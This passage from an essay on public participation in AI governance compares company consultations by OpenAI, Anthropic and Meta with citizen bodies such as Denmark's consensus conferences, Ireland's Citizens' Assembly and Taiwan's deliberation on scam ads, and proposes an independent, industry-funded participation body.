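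In every row of the table, the company decided what to do with the answers. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein ranked kinds of public participation on a ladder with eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Groves and colleagues placed the methods their interviewees knew on this ladder, with surveys at the bottom, consultation in the middle and citizens' juries near the top. By that ordering, the Claude interviews and the Model Spec rankings belong near the bottom and Meta's forums near the top. But Arnstein ranked participation by how much power it gives people, and a forum gives them no more power than a questionnaire if its sponsor can ignore it. The Constitutional AI experiment used simple votes on a website, yet its participants had more influence over the agenda than those at any of Meta's forums.

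One complaint from critics who accuse companies of participation-washing is that organizers use people's time and knowledge without giving them a fair return. The sociologist Mona Sloane and her colleagues have made this argument about unrecognized labor in AI, and payment can address part of it. Ubuntu-AI, one of OpenAI's grant teams, built a platform that pays African artists and designers when they contribute material on their work to machine learning.

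The other complaint is that a consultation makes a company look accountable when it isn't. This is fair only if the company misleads participants about how much influence they have. OpenAI said in 2023 that its results would not be binding, and it told applicants to guard against participation-washing. The House of Lords committee had asked for similar frankness in 2000. A company that calls nonbinding advice "democratic" still invites misunderstanding, as British ministers learned after "GM Nation?", because most people associate the word with votes that count. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which the participants "ultimately decide", and its exercises on the Model Spec do not meet that definition.

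Unrepresentative samples make the problem worse. The Model Spec exercise left out people who cannot read English, Anthropic's constitution exercise left out those who had not followed AI, and the interviews left out everyone without a Claude account. Groves and colleagues cite a warning that companies can come to treat users as a stand-in for society. People who are affected by AI without choosing to use it, such as a clerk whose employer has bought a chatbot, are the least likely to appear in any of these samples.

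The companies' best reply is that consultation was never meant to replace government. OpenAI called its grants "complements rather than substitutes for regulation" and said that decisions about the most powerful systems need strong public oversight. This division of labor is reasonable, because a legislature cannot vote on whether a chatbot should cite sources when discussing a politician, and someone outside the company should have a view on it.

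Consultations can complement regulation only if the regulation exists, and companies have some influence over that. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI thanked its president, Greg Brockman, for his help. He has since backed a political fund for candidates who favor light regulation. A company cannot easily call its consultations a complement to rules that its leaders are spending money to keep weak. Anthropic is in a stronger position because it supported California's SB 53, though critics suspect it of wanting rules that suit it.

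### Engagement run by other bodies

Most of the weaknesses arise because the same company chooses the questions, runs the exercise and judges the results. Public bodies have separated these jobs in several ways.

In the 1980s the Danish parliament set up a board of technology, which recruited panels of around 15 ordinary citizens for what it called consensus conferences. After two weekends of preparation, each panel wrote the questions, chose the experts and drafted a public report. The first conference, on gene technology in 1987, is often credited with persuading parliament to leave genetically modified animals out of a research program. No AI company has let a panel set its own agenda to this extent. The model depended on politicians' goodwill, however, and parliament ended the board's public funding in 2011.

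Ireland went furthest in requiring the organizer to respond. When its parliament created a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a chair in 2016, it required the government to respond to every recommendation. The assembly recommended liberalizing the country's abortion law, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. AI companies could accept the same duty to respond and still make every decision themselves. OpenAI came close when it listed the changes it had refused, but it was under no obligation to do so.

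In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry used public deliberation to address fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI-generated images of celebrities. It texted 200,000 random phone numbers and brought together about 450 people online. A few months later, parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers and take responsibility for scams. Unlike a company running its own consultation, the ministry could turn participants' ideas into rules for every company.

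A company can also fund a body and give it the final say on some decisions. Meta funds an Oversight Board through a trust, and since January 2021 the board has made binding decisions on whether particular posts stay up on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must also reply publicly to the board's policy recommendations. The members are lawyers, academics and journalists rather than a sample of the public, and Meta decides how to apply their rulings more broadly. Still, the board shows that a technology company can give up control over a limited set of questions and stay in business. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint company directors, has more power over the company as a whole, but the public does not help choose its members.

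None of these arrangements would automatically win trust. "GM Nation?" had an independent steering board, but confidence in the government's regulation of GM food was lower after it than before. A panel run by an American federal agency could inherit the public's distrust of the government on AI. Independent experts would start with more trust, since about twice as many people in Anthropic's survey trusted them as trusted the federal government.

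That points toward a body that neither a company nor a single government controls. Several of the practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted the industry to pool its resources for public participation, and most saw a role for regulation in encouraging it. Two cited American regulators' expectation that medical device makers involve patients. AI companies could pay into a common fund while an independent organization recruited the participants, let them choose the subjects and published everything. Each company would promise beforehand to answer every recommendation by a fixed date. The companies would keep most of their decisions, but none could make the organizers repeat a consultation to get a different answer.
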